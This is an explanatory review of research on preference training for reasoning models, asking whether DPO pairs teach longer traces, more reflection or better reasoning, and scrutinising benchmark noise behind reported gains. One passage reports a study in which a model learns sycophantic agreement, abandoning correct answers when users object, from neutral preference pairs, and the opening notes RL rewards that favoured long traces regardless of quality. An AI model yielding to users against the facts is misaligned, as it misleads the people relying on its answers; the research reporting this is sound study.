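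*ERR+* (2026) reports this problem in reinforcement learning with a reward for steps that reduce the model's uncertainty. With no adjustment for length, long traces were rewarded regardless of quality. Dividing the total reward by length penalised hard problems that needed long solutions. Dividing by the logarithm of the length worked best in a test on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, because a longer trace then needs less progress per token to get the same reward.

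## The view that longer and more reflective traces deserve to be preferred

If extra text gives a model more computation and more chances to catch a mistake, it is reasonable to prefer long traces, and the resulting growth in length is intended rather than a bias.

### More text, more computation

Nearly all large language models are transformers, which pass their input through a fixed stack of layers. A model with 60 layers can therefore do at most 60 steps in sequence before it produces a token. But each token becomes input for the next pass. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) argues that the limit on sequential steps therefore rises from the number of layers to the number of tokens in the trace.

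Suppose a puzzle lists 1,000 swaps of five cups and asks for their final order. A model that writes down the order after every swap does one easy step at a time, while a model that must answer at once has to work out all the swaps in a single pass through its layers.

*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows how the benefit depends on the trace's length. If the trace grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, the model gains very little. If it grows in proportion to the input, the model can recognise any pattern that a machine with fixed memory can check, which covers the cups. If it grows polynomially, the model can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer solves in polynomial time. According to the survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026), almost all known results place transformers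 without a trace inside TC⁰, a class of problems that constant-depth circuits can solve. Theorists believe that TC⁰ is much smaller than polynomial time, but the survey lists the question as open.

The content of the extra tokens also matters. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) describes problems that transformers learned to solve perfectly with meaningless filler tokens but could not solve without them. Filler adds only parallel computation, though, because no filler token carries an intermediate result forward. *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (2025) proves that fixed-depth transformers with a polynomial amount of blank padding can solve exactly the problems in TC⁰. Padding a trace with "hmm" would provide at most this smaller benefit.

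These theorems describe what a transformer could compute with suitable weights, and how that changes as traces grow with the input. They cannot establish whether a trained model does better with 11,000 tokens than with 9,000.

Longer traces also leave room for checking. Suppose a solution has 20 steps and the model gets each one right 98% of the time. All 20 will then be right about 67% of the time. If the model re-checks every step and repairs half of its errors, the figure rises to about 82%. But if re-checking also introduces errors into 1% of the correct steps, the figure falls back to 67%. The argument therefore holds only if checking corrects more errors than it introduces.

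### Extra thinking in use

Experiments with trained models partly support the argument. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) describes budget forcing, in which software blocks the marker that would end the trace and appends "Wait" so that the model keeps reasoning. The accuracy of s1-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model, rose as it generated more tokens.

*GIM* (2026) measured newer models at several thinking settings. Moving from low to high raised Claude 4.6 Opus by 0.92 logits and GPT 5.4 by 0.62, gains comparable to the gap between two frontier models. In the simplest model of such a scale, these gains raise a 50% chance of answering a question correctly to about 72% and 65%. An essay on reinforcement learning, *How well does RL scale*, also attributes most of one reasoning model's improvement to length. The training helped somewhat at a fixed trace length, but it helped much more by letting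 the model make good use of traces about 30 times longer.

Longer reasoning does not improve accuracy indefinitely. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) gave two 32-billion-parameter models budgets from 500 to 16,000 tokens on 60 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. Each additional 500 tokens helped less than the last, and accuracy fell beyond 12,000 tokens. Better models also need less text to reach the same score. According to Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden*, o4-mini used about 43 million output tokens to score about 27% on the FrontierMath benchmark in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 used about 5 million that December.

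All of this concerns how long an already trained model thinks. Training a model to prefer long traces is a different intervention, so it needs separate evidence.

### Thinking Preference Optimization

In *Thinking Preference Optimization*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025) first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 17,000 traces from DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the model's accuracy, response length and use of words such as "wait" and "hmm" all rose quickly, then levelled off after about 1,200 training steps. Collecting more R1 traces is expensive, so Yang and colleagues reused the ones they had as the chosen responses in preference pairs. The rejected responses came from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, a small model that writes short solutions.

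The two models reached the same answer in 8,080 of the pairs, so neither trace could be preferred for its answer. Their answers differed in another 2,000. The R1 data had already been filtered to remove wrong mathematical answers, so the chosen trace is probably the correct one in most of those 2,000 pairs. Training on up to a fifth of the pairs may therefore reward correctness as well as length.

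Yang and colleagues then ran DPO with $\beta=0.01$ on three starting models: their own, DeepSeek's official R1-distilled 7-billion-parameter model, and Bespoke-Stratos-7B, which others had trained on the same 17,000 traces. The table gives accuracy in per cent before and after DPO. GPQA-Diamond contains 198 hard science questions, GSM8K contains 1,319 school word problems, and OlympiadBench contains olympiad mathematics problems.

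| Test | Their own SFT model | R1-distilled model | Bespoke-Stratos-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 82.8 → 83.4 | 87.4 → 91.2 | 84.0 → 82.8 |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0 → 26.7 | 56.7 → 43.3 | 20.0 → 23.3 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 35.4 → 36.9 | 47.0 → 49.5 | 37.9 → 43.4 |
| GSM8K | 93.9 → 93.0 | 87.2 → 87.6 | 92.9 → 93.3 |
| OlympiadBench | 44.5 → 46.9 | 58.6 → 58.6 | 44.1 → 48.5 |
| Mean accuracy | 55.3 → 57.4 | 67.4 → 66.0 | 55.8 → 58.3 |
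| Mean length in tokens | 9,117 → 11,040 | 5,341 → 5,910 | 8,813 → 9,549 |

Responses grew longer on every test for every model. Yang and colleagues plot the number of reflection markers for their own model without reporting exact values, and the curves turn upward again once DPO begins. They counted markers only in correct answers, to exclude traces that repeat "wait" without making progress.

In one of their examples, the model has to count the two-digit numbers that divide both 100 and 150. Before DPO, it dismisses 10 as a single-digit number and answers 2. After DPO, it also starts with 2, but then it goes through the candidates one by one, finds 10, 25 and 50, notices the discrepancy and corrects its answer to 3. The extra tokens spent on that check were useful, but the trace then confirms the same three numbers again and again.

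### Where the 8.6% comes from

The paper's abstract reports that the method increases accuracy by 8.6% and output length by 25.9%. Both figures are averages of the relative changes on the five tests for Yang and colleagues' own SFT model. The accuracy changes are 0.7%, 33.5%, 4.2%, −0.9% and 5.4%. The 33.5% comes from AIME, which has 30 questions, where the model solved eight instead of six. Those two extra questions account for more than three-quarters of the 8.6% gain. Without AIME, the average relative gain is about 2.4%.

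The gains look smaller when counted in questions. The model solved three more problems on MATH500, two more on AIME and three more on GPQA-Diamond, but about 12 fewer on GSM8K. The best evidence that this model improved is its 2.4-point rise on OlympiadBench.

The same formula gives −2.7% for the R1-distilled model, because it answered 13 AIME questions correctly, down from 17. Yang and colleagues warn in a note that the small size of the test makes this decline look larger than it is. The warning is fair, but it applies equally to the rise behind the 8.6%.

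Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) measured this noise in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* by running two of the same starting models, without further training, on AIME 2024 with ten random seeds. The R1-distilled model averaged 52.3% with a standard deviation of 6.3 points, so 56.7% and 43.3% are both within about one and a half standard deviations of its average. Bespoke-Stratos-7B averaged 20.3% with a standard deviation of 4.3 points, so a rise from 20.0% to 23.3% is unremarkable.

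Hochlehnert and colleagues' results also cast doubt on the other figure in Yang and colleagues' abstract, the R1-distilled model's rise from 87.4% to 91.2% on MATH500. Hochlehnert and colleagues measured the model without the preference training at 94.1%, above both numbers. They also show that prompts, sampling settings and output length limits can all shift scores, so results from different set-ups are not strictly comparable. But Yang and colleagues' starting score was almost seven points lower, which suggests that their test understated what the model could already do, and some of the apparent gain may come from that.

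A smaller gain does seem real for the models that learned from the 17,000 traces. Yang and colleagues tested Bespoke-Stratos-7B at three temperatures (temperature controls how randomly a model picks its tokens). Averaged across the three, accuracy rose on every test, and the mean for all tests went from 52.4% to 54.7%. In another experiment with models of 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters, the mean rose by 1.6, 1.0 and 2.7 points. Individual results still varied widely. On GPQA-Diamond, Bespoke-Stratos-7B lost 4.1 points at the lowest temperature and gained 7.2 at the middle one.

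### Three differences in every pair

Even a reliable gain of two points would not show that length caused it. As in other pairs from a strong and a weak model, the traces differ in several ways at once. The R1 traces are longer, contain more reflection markers and probably contain better reasoning too. Learning to write more, to say "wait" or to reason more like R1 would each have reduced the loss, so we cannot tell from the study which of these changes helped.

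Yang and colleagues trained Bespoke-Stratos-7B on each of three sets of 1,000 pairs, in which the chosen trace was longer by an average of 621, 1,525 or 4,758. Mean accuracy was 58.2% with the smallest gap, 55.2% with the middle one and 55.7% with the largest. If the preference for length were what helped, the largest gap should have produced the highest accuracy. Most of the difference in accuracy comes from AIME, and without it the means are 66.0%, 65.6% and 65.5%. Yang and colleagues suggest that a smaller gap helps because the two traces are more alike. But the sets contain different problems, and R1 probably wrote less on the easier ones, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of length.

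Comparing traces from the same model removes one of the three differences. Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025), in *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, collected 16 traces per question from each of ten reasoning models. For most models, shorter traces for the same question were more often correct. Traces with a smaller share of text devoted to reviewing earlier steps were also more often correct, although Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed the opposite on mathematics. The best predictor of correctness was the share of steps in abandoned attempts.

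This could simply mean that a model writes more when it is stuck, in which case the length would be a harmless symptom. To test this, Feng and colleagues cut abandoned attempts out of incorrect traces and had the model continue from there. DeepSeek-R1 reached the right answer 20.9% of the time with the first abandoned attempt left in and 29.4% of the time with it removed. For the last abandoned attempt, the figures were 9.7% and 23.8%. Failed exploration therefore damages the reasoning that follows, even after the model has abandoned it. This is the most serious problem for the view, which assumes that a failed attempt only adds tokens.

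Feng and colleagues did not train on their traces, and the evidence from training is mixed. *Think-RM* (2025) used SFT to teach a judge model to reason before comparing two responses. Training on the longest available trace for each item gave higher accuracy on every benchmark than training on the shortest. But *SteadyThought* (Peng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) raised accuracy with pairs that favour fewer changes of direction, which also shortened the traces.

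*Marco-o1 v2*, by Yin, Zhao and colleagues (2025), comes nearest to isolating length under DPO. They built traces by tree search, using the same general-purpose models throughout, and always paired a correct trace with an incorrect one. They then compared training sets of long, medium and short traces by how often the trained model produced ineffective output, such as a loop that never reaches an answer. On the MATH benchmark, this happened 28.4% of the time after training on long traces and 16.2% after training on short ones. For instructions in Chinese, the figures were 32.3% and 1.9%. The pattern reversed on AIME, with 51.7% for long traces and 60.0% for short ones, which fits the idea that hard problems need longer reasoning.

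In preliminary experiments, Yin and colleagues saw no such effect of length in SFT, so they recommend the longest traces for SFT and the shortest for DPO. Together with the result from *Think-RM*, this suggests that long traces can be good examples to imitate but poor ones to reward through a loss that sums over tokens. The comparison is limited because it measures failures to answer rather than accuracy, and the long traces may have contained more detours than the short ones.

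A clean test would draw every trace from one model, keep only those with correct answers, and pair a long trace with a short one for the same problem. Both traces in a pair would have similar rates of reflection markers and similar shares of abandoned steps. Researchers could then train three copies of a model on the same pairs, marking the long trace as chosen for the first copy, the short trace for the second, and a random trace from each pair for the third. The third copy would show how much improvement comes from further training on these texts alone. A second set of pairs, matched for length, would differ only in their rate of reflection markers.

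The test should also include the original model under budget forcing, with as many tokens as the long-trace copy uses. If it does equally well, the preference training has taught the model only to write longer traces. On a test as small as AIME, these comparisons would all need at least the ten seeds that Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend.

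## The view that pairs teach reasoning quality through contrast

On the contrast view, the model learns from the difference between the two traces in a pair, so it may learn as much from the rejected trace as from the chosen one. Training moves the model further in whatever direction separates the better trace from the worse one.

### Right answers against wrong ones

Pang and colleagues gave an early demonstration in 2024, with correct and incorrect solutions that Llama 2 70B Chat had written itself. The term they added to the DPO loss is ordinary imitation of the chosen solution, averaged over its length:

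$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}-\frac{\alpha}{T_w}\log\pi_\theta(z_w\mid x),\qquad \alpha=1.$$

After each round, the trained model wrote new solutions for the next round and served as that round's reference model. Accuracy on the GSM8K word problems rose from 73.1% after the first round to 78.0%, 81.1% and 81.6% after the next three. The new solutions mattered, because a single round with twice as many pairs reached only 74.8%.

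Imitating the correct solutions without any rejected ones gave 65.2% accuracy, so including the wrong solutions added about eight points in the first round. This may be because imitation raised the probability of both right and wrong solutions, whereas the combined loss raised it for the right ones and lowered it for the wrong ones. But plain DPO, which uses contrast alone, did worse than imitation, at 61.8%. On the harder MATH problems, plain DPO left accuracy at 12.4%, about where it had started, while the combined method reached 20.8% after three rounds.

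These were short solutions from a model released in 2023, and every chosen solution had the right answer. Later work dropped that requirement.

### Two weak responses and a stronger model

In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) propose that two weak responses can improve a stronger model if one is better than the other, a quality gap they call the "delta". Under this hypothesis, training on the pairs can take the model beyond the quality of the chosen responses, even when imitating those responses would not help the model or would harm it.

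Geng and colleagues start their main experiment from Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an 8-billion-parameter chat model that averages 57.2 on 11 benchmarks. Its developers had trained it further on preference pairs from much larger models, ranked by GPT-4o. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts but took every chosen response from one small model and every rejected response from an even smaller one, without using a judge to rank them.

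| Chosen over rejected | Chosen model's average | Rejected model's average | Tülu after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 38.7 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 34.3 | 59.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 45.8 | 63.4 |
| Tülu's original pairs | various larger models | various models | 63.0 |

Training on data from the best pair of small models matched the results of training on the original data. About a third of the gain comes from one chat benchmark, AlpacaEval 2, where the score rose from 12.2 to 36.1. One of the small models, Qwen 2.5 3B, scores 63.1 on MATH, twice Tülu's 31.2, so Tülu's rise to 42.6 on that test could be ordinary learning from a better teacher. That explanation is less likely for GSM8K, where Llama 3.2 3B scores 75.7, slightly below Tülu's 76.0, but training on its pairs raised Tülu's score to 81.5.

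Geng and colleagues then tried all 21 pairings of seven Qwen 2.5 models and had GPT-4o score the responses from 1 to 5. Tülu improved more as the average score gap between the paired responses grew to about 0.55 points, after which the gains levelled off. Training Tülu to prefer the 72-billion-parameter model's responses to those of the 32- or 14-billion-parameter model made it worse. Both responses in a pair became less likely during that training, and since both were far better than Tülu's own, Tülu may have been unlearning good behaviour.

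### Why a difference can point the right way

Geng and colleagues prove a version of the hypothesis for logistic regression, where each model is a direction in space. Let $w^*$ be the perfect model, $s$ the student, $c$ the teacher whose labels training favours and $r$ the weaker teacher, all of length 1. A model labels a data point $x$ as 1 if its inner product with $x$ is zero or more, and as 0 otherwise. If the points are spread evenly in every direction, a model's accuracy depends only on its angle to $w^*$. The cosines of these angles for $s$, $c$ and $r$ are $\alpha_s$, $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha_r$.

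Training makes $c$'s label more likely and $r$'s label less likely. Where the teachers agree, the two effects cancel. Averaged over all points, what remains is a push in the direction $c-r$, and

$$\langle c-r,\,w^*\rangle=\alpha_c-\alpha_r>0.$$

The push therefore points partly towards the perfect model, however poor both teachers are. It also has a part at right angles to $w^*$, which comes from the teachers' errors. Taking the derivative of the student's cosine along the push shows that the student improves at first if

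$$\kappa=(\alpha_c-\alpha_r)(1-\alpha_s^2)-\alpha_s\,\langle s_\perp,\,(c-r)_\perp\rangle>0,$$

where $\perp$ marks the part of a vector at right angles to $w^*$. The subtracted term does harm when the teachers' errors line up with the student's own. In a space with many dimensions, two random directions are almost always close to perpendicular, so this term is usually tiny.

For a student with 80% accuracy and teachers with 70% and 60%, the cosines are 0.81, 0.59 and 0.31, and the useful term is about 0.28 × 0.35, or 0.10. With more than 2,000 dimensions, at least 90% of such teacher pairs improve the student. Training has to stop in time, because the teachers' errors build up along with the useful signal.

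The proof assumes that the teachers' errors are random, but two language models from the same family are unlikely to differ at random. If the larger one uses more headings, nearly every pair favours using more headings, and more data only makes this effect more reliable.

### What else the contrast transmits

An experiment by Geng and colleagues strongly supports the idea that models extrapolate from the difference between paired responses, although the difference they tested was purely stylistic. They started with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model that wrote an average of 5.9 bold section headings per response. Training it with DPO to prefer responses with three headings to responses with two raised the average to 81.1, and the model ended up putting nearly every word in bold. Training it to imitate the three-heading responses instead lowered the average to 4.4. With the DPO labels reversed,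 the model wrote 1.1 headings, and with three headings in both responses, it wrote 6.1.

They also ran a reversal test for quality. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to prefer its own responses to those of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, and its average score on eight benchmarks rose from 63.9 to 64.3. Training with the labels reversed lowered the average to 63.2. The small gain therefore depended on the direction of the preference.

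The implicit reward was divided by the number of tokens, and in all three main datasets the chosen responses were shorter on average. For the best pair, chosen responses averaged 709 tokens and rejected ones 777. A general preference for longer text is therefore unlikely to explain the results. But the averages could mislead, because the smaller models sometimes repeated themselves until they reached the length limit. In some of the printed examples, the chosen response is longer because it gives more detail, or includes reasoning where the rejected response has only an answer. No experiment matched chosen and rejected responses for length or format.

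Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, work out how much a fixed pair of generators gives away. If a feature such as a bulleted list appears in a share $p_c$ of the chosen model's responses and $p_r$ of the rejected model's, a rule that looks only at this feature identifies the chosen response with accuracy

$$\tfrac12+\tfrac12\,|p_c-p_r|.$$

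If 80% of chosen responses and 30% of rejected ones contain lists, the presence of a list alone predicts which response was chosen with 75% accuracy, regardless of the dataset's size. Using many generators can weaken this cue, because a model that often uses lists will sometimes write the rejected response.

Their experiments went against the hypothesis. Training OLMo 2 1B on a dataset of judge-ranked responses from many models raised its average on four benchmarks by 4.80 points. When they replaced the responses with ones from a single pair of models, the average change over several such pairs was −0.14 points. Yet across their runs, the trained models were about 27% more accurate at telling chosen from rejected responses when the data came from a single pair. The models had learned to recognise a difference that did not help on the benchmarks. That difference was not always length, since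 in one pair of OLMo 2 models the chosen response was longer only 48% of the time and the results were still poor. Increasing the number of generators to nine, without a judge, helped three of four models but did not close the gap.

Geng and colleagues had found no such gap when they trained OLMo 2 7B. The two studies trained different models and used different prompts, and neither study explains the disagreement. Curci and colleagues also switched off reasoning in their generators, so results could differ for long traces.

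Contrast can pass on behavior as well as formatting. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, examined Olmo 3 Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter model that answers without a reasoning trace. They asked it factual questions it could answer, objected to its correct answers and counted how often it gave in. The rate was 12% after SFT and 32% after DPO. About half of the preference data paired responses from Qwen3 32B with responses from Qwen3 0.6B, and the larger model gives in 22.5 times as often as the smaller one. Training on those pairs alone produced a rate of 35%, which fell to 0.6% when the preference labels were reversed.

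Users rarely dispute an answer in the data. Blank and colleagues found 11 conversations in which the user corrects a fact, and in none of them does the chosen response abandon a correct answer. Yet the model picked up a trait that nobody would have found by reading the pairs. This is encouraging for the contrast view, because sound reasoning could pass from one model to another in the same way. It also means that even when the average gap between two generators is good, their other differences may not be.

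### Olmo 3 Think

Ettinger and colleagues applied the hypothesis to long reasoning traces, using the same two Qwen3 models with their thinking mode switched on. They used a single pair because too few open models wrote reasoning traces to form the kind of varied pool they used for chat. Since experiments with long traces are expensive, they chose the mix of prompts based on trials with ordinary responses. Only about a third of the 200,000 prompts concern mathematics, code or science. The rest are mostly chat, instruction-following and general tasks.

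An experiment tested whether the rejected traces mattered by training two copies of a 7-billion-parameter model that had completed SFT. One copy learned to imitate the Qwen3 32B traces, and the other learned through DPO to prefer those traces to the Qwen3 0.6B traces.

| Test | Qwen3 0.6B | Qwen3 32B | Model before | After imitation | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 11.2 | 80.3 | 71.0 | 61.0 | 75.7 |
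| AIME 2025 | 15.2 | 71.0 | 58.8 | 52.8 | 66.3 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 34.4 | 89.6 | 67.0 | 55.1 | 72.6 |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 29.8 | 78.2 | 56.5 | 49.8 | 60.9 |
| GPQA (science) | 27.2 | 64.7 | 45.1 | 40.2 | 48.4 |
| MMLU (knowledge) | 55.8 | 88.8 | 76.1 | 72.6 | 75.5 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 62.3 | 87.4 | 79.7 | 76.0 | 75.2 |
| Average of ten tests | 35.1 | 83.2 | 70.3 | 64.5 | 72.9 |

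Training the model to imitate the chosen traces lowered its score by 5.8 points, while training it to prefer those traces to worse ones raised its score by 2.6 points. Ettinger and colleagues suspect that imitation hurt because the traces were weaker than those the model had already learned from in SFT. That is hard to reconcile with the scores, because Qwen3 32B, which produced the chosen traces, beats the model on every test in the table. The choice of prompts could also explain the drop, since imitating traces for chat requests gives little practice in mathematics or programming. Because the chosen traces came from a much better reasoner, the gain from preference training is not an example of weak data improving a stronger model.

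The experiment shows that the rejected traces changed the outcome, but it can't show which of their properties did so, because it doesn't hold length, repetition or vocabulary fixed. For the Olmo 3 Instruct pairs, the team did take steps to favour concise responses.

The released models show a similar pattern. In the 32-billion-parameter version, DPO raised AIME 2025 from 66.2 to 70.7 and LiveCodeBench from 75.8 to 81.9. The 7-billion-parameter version rose from 57.6 to 62.7 on AIME 2025 and from 67.8 to 75.1 on LiveCodeBench. These gains are well outside the noise. Ettinger and colleagues averaged 32 attempts at each AIME problem, and repeated runs of AIME 2024 typically varied by about half a point. But the larger model lost 3.3 points on IFEval, and the smaller one lost 2.0 on both IFEval and MATH.

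Most of the improvement from DPO remained after reinforcement learning. After 1,000 steps of RLVR, the 7-billion-parameter model's average score rose from 70.1 to 71.9 when it started from SFT and from 72.7 to 74.1 when it started from DPO. The advantage from DPO shrank from 2.6 to 2.2 points, and DPO without RLVR scored higher than RLVR without DPO. The advantage lasted on tests that RLVR did not improve, but both starting points reached about the same level on tests that RLVR targets directly, such as the Omega mathematics problems. Each figure comes from one run, and 1,000 steps is fairly short. The team later trained the 32-billion-parameter model for 2,300 steps, and it was still improving, so a longer run might erase the difference.

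Ettinger and colleagues also measured pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts at a problem succeeds. On both AIME tests, the DPO model still had an advantage over the SFT model at 32 attempts. That advantage should shrink as $k$ grows if DPO only made the model more consistent on problems it could already solve, so the DPO model could evidently solve some problems that the SFT model rarely or never did. Better reasoning would explain this, but so would longer traces, which leave room for more approaches.

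### Decomposing the delta

Lee and colleagues tested the hypothesis on traces from models weaker than the student. The student was Nemotron-8B, a reasoning model that solves 61.0% of the AIME 2024 problems. The chosen traces came from s1-7B, which solves 18.5%, and the rejected ones from s1-3B, which solves 4.8%. The prompts were 16,500 mathematics problems, and nobody checked whether the traces' answers were correct.

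Imitating the s1-7B traces made the student worse at mathematics, but DPO on the pairs made it better. It improved about as much as it did with DPO on traces from the far stronger DeepSeek-R1, where a checker had confirmed that the chosen answer was right and the rejected one wrong. This result meets both conditions of the hypothesis for long traces, since the chosen data is too weak to imitate and the comparison still helps.

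In the next experiment, s1-3B still supplied the rejected traces, but stronger models replaced s1-7B as the source of the chosen ones. Mathematics scores barely changed, perhaps because the student model was already good at mathematics. Scores in science and programming, which the training data did not cover, rose with the strength of the model that wrote the chosen traces.

To find out what had changed in the pairs, Lee and colleagues had a judge model, GPT-OSS-120b, rate each trace from 1 to 5 on five dimensions:

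- **Factuality:** the trace uses the values and conditions given in the problem.
- **Strategy coherence:** the overall plan suits the problem.
- **Step coherence:** each step follows from the one before.
- **Computational precision:** the arithmetic and algebra contain no errors.
- **Signal-to-noise:** the trace avoids redundant work, digressions and commentary on itself.

The table gives the average lead of the chosen trace over the s1-3B trace.

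| Chosen model | Step coherence | Factuality | Precision | Strategy | Signal-to-noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1-7B | 0.96 | 1.06 | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.53 |
| s1-14B | 1.60 | 1.54 | 1.39 | 1.44 | 0.94 |
| Nemotron-4B | 1.77 | 1.68 | 1.56 | 1.54 | 0.74 |
| Nemotron-8B | 2.01 | 1.70 | 1.71 | 1.74 | 1.18 |
| s1-32B | 2.00 | 1.71 | 1.67 | 1.76 | 1.21 |
| Nemotron-49B | 2.08 | 1.77 | 1.69 | 1.81 | 1.34 |

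All five leads widen as the chosen model improves, and Lee and colleagues credit this widening for the gains in science and programming. The signal-to-noise column is evidence against the simplest length explanation, because the judge deducts points for padding and still scored the chosen traces higher. But anything else that changes with a model's ability would follow the same trend, including format and the tendency to get stuck in a loop. With six generators from two families, the trend can't separate these from reasoning quality.

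In their selection experiment, they took the pairs with s1-32B chosen over s1-3B and trained only on those where s1-32B had the largest lead on one dimension. The best 1,000 pairs raised accuracy by up to 2.0 points on easier mathematics, 2.3 on harder mathematics and 0.8 on science. With 5,000 pairs, accuracy on harder mathematics was within 0.65 points of the 60% reached with all 16,500. Selecting by step coherence most consistently gave the best or nearly the best result.

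Lee and colleagues did not train on 5,000 randomly chosen pairs, so their results don't establish that the model learns from step coherence. Geng and colleagues found that a subset of their data was typically slightly better than the whole, so 5,000 random pairs might have done just as well. Step coherence also overlaps with strategy coherence. Of the 1,000 pairs with the largest lead in step coherence, 87.1% are also among the top 1,000 for strategy coherence.

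### Preferring the wrong answer

In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee and colleagues sampled traces from Nemotron-4B on 3,500 problems and built four sets of pairs: correct over incorrect, correct over correct, incorrect over incorrect, and incorrect over correct. Surprisingly, training on any of the four sets raised Nemotron-8B's mathematics score, from about 71.1% to between 71.9% and 73.0%. Correct over incorrect did best and incorrect over incorrect did worst. In science, scores ranged from 56.63% to 57.26%, and the two sets that rejected incorrect traces did slightly better than the others.

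Lee and colleagues infer that much of the signal must lie in the quality of the reasoning, because the correctness of the answer made so little difference. But all the traces came from one model, and sound reasoning leads to right answers more often than unsound reasoning does, so the correct traces should be better reasoned on average. Training the student to prefer the incorrect ones should then have taught it worse reasoning and lowered its score, as reversing the labels did for Geng and colleagues, but its score went up.

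The pairs with two correct traces raise a similar difficulty. Lee and colleagues don't describe a rule for deciding which of the two to prefer. If the choice was random, the better-reasoned trace was preferred half the time, so the effect of reasoning quality should have cancelled out.

By a rough calculation, contrast accounts for little of the gain. Training on pairs that preferred correct traces over incorrect ones gained 1.9 points, and training on the reversed pairs gained at least 0.8. If each gain is the sum of a general effect of training and a contrast effect, and reversing the labels flips the sign of only the contrast effect, then the general effect is the average of the two gains, at least 1.35 points. The contrast between right and wrong then adds at most 0.55 points.

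Length is one of several things that could produce a gain under both labellings. Wrong solutions tend to be longer than right ones, so the reversed pairs probably favoured longer traces, and the extra computation may have raised accuracy even though the model was learning from worse arguments. The usual pairs could have helped for a different reason, by teaching the model to avoid errors. Length would not explain a gain from pairs of correct traces in random order, where neither side is consistently longer.

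The way Lee and colleagues selected their models could account for all four gains. In their appendix on training, they report keeping the best-performing checkpoint from just before the loss converged, and they mention no separate set of problems for choosing it. If they chose it by test score, some gain would appear even if training had done nothing. For example, if checkpoints vary by half a point around the same true accuracy, the best of five will on average be about 0.6 points above it, which is most of the smallest gain.

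The appendices cover the judge's instructions, the overlap between selected sets, the generators' benchmark scores and the training settings, but they include no length-matched control and don't give the lengths of the traces. Lee and colleagues also don't mention dividing the implicit reward by length. Their $\beta$ of 0.2 is close to values used with the summed loss, whereas Geng and colleagues, who did divide by length, tried 5 and 10. Differences in length could therefore have had their full effect on training.

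The researchers could measure the general effect of training directly by adding a fifth set with the same correct and incorrect traces but random labels, if they picked the checkpoint using separate problems.

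## Whether the gain survives when length is controlled

The three views imply different outcomes when developers choose the shorter trace in each pair. If pairs mainly teach length, the model should write less and any gain in accuracy should disappear. If longer and more reflective traces are better, the model should do worse, especially on hard problems. If the model learns from differences in reasoning quality, its accuracy should stay the same or improve, as long as the shorter trace is at least as well reasoned.

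### Choosing the shortest correct trace

In *Pruning Long Chain-of-Thought of Large Reasoning Models via Small-Scale Preference Optimization*, Hong, Liu and colleagues (2025) built pairs that differ mainly in length. They had the R1-distilled 7-billion-parameter model write 16 responses to each of 1,389 mathematics problems, kept the 988 problems that it solved every time, and paired the shortest response to each problem with the longest. The same model wrote both traces and both answers are right, so the label can't reflect a difference in authorship or correctness. The traces probably still differ in content, since the longest of 16 attempts is the most likely to contain detours.

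When Hong and colleagues ranked the model's 16 responses by length, accuracy was about the same for the seven shortest and fell only among the longest. The model could exceed 90% accuracy with about 2,200 tokens but averaged about 7,000 on the same problems.

Their loss, Length Controlled Preference Optimization (LCPO), starts from the average log-probability per token, as SimPO does, and turns it into odds. For a response $z$ of $T$ tokens, let

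$$p_\theta(z\mid x)=\exp\Big(\tfrac{1}{T}\log\pi_\theta(z\mid x)\Big),$$

which is the geometric mean of its token probabilities. The loss for a pair is

$$\mathcal L_{\text{LCPO}}=-\log\sigma\left(\log\frac{p_\theta(z_w\mid x)}{1-p_\theta(z_w\mid x)}-\log\frac{p_\theta(z_l\mid x)}{1-p_\theta(z_l\mid x)}\right).$$

If the chosen trace has an average log-probability of −0.4 per token and the rejected trace −0.5, then $p_\theta$ is 0.670 for the chosen trace and 0.607 for the rejected one. The log-odds are 0.71 and 0.43, and the loss is 0.564. These values are the same whether the traces have 2,000 tokens or 8,000.

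LCPO's formula is the comparison term from an older loss called ORPO, which also has a term that trains the model to imitate the chosen response. Hong and colleagues dropped the imitation term. They point out that $-\log p_\theta$ equals $-\log\sigma$ of the log-odds, so imitating a response amounts to comparing it with one whose log-odds are fixed at zero. The imitation term therefore keeps pushing the model towards the exact wording of the chosen trace even after the model clearly prefers it to the rejected one. When they gave ORPO's comparison term about ten times the weight of its imitation term, its results approached LCPO's.

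They trained the model with each loss for 50 steps of eight pairs.

| Training | MATH500 accuracy | MATH500 tokens | GSM8K accuracy | GSM8K tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.2 | 4,223 | 91.8 | 1,677 |
| SFT | 91.0 | 3,844 | 89.4 | 805 |
| DPO | 92.0 | 2,823 | 92.8 | 1,059 |
| SimPO | 91.8 | 3,750 | 92.9 | 1,687 |
| ORPO | 91.2 | 3,137 | 91.4 | 988 |
| LCPO | 91.4 | 2,033 | 93.0 | 796 |

Training with DPO cut the tokens used on MATH500 by a third and the number of problems solved by one out of 500. LCPO cut tokens by half and problems solved by four. The ranking of the loss functions is less certain, because SimPO's learning rate was a tenth of that used for DPO and LCPO, and it may not have changed the model much in only 50 steps.

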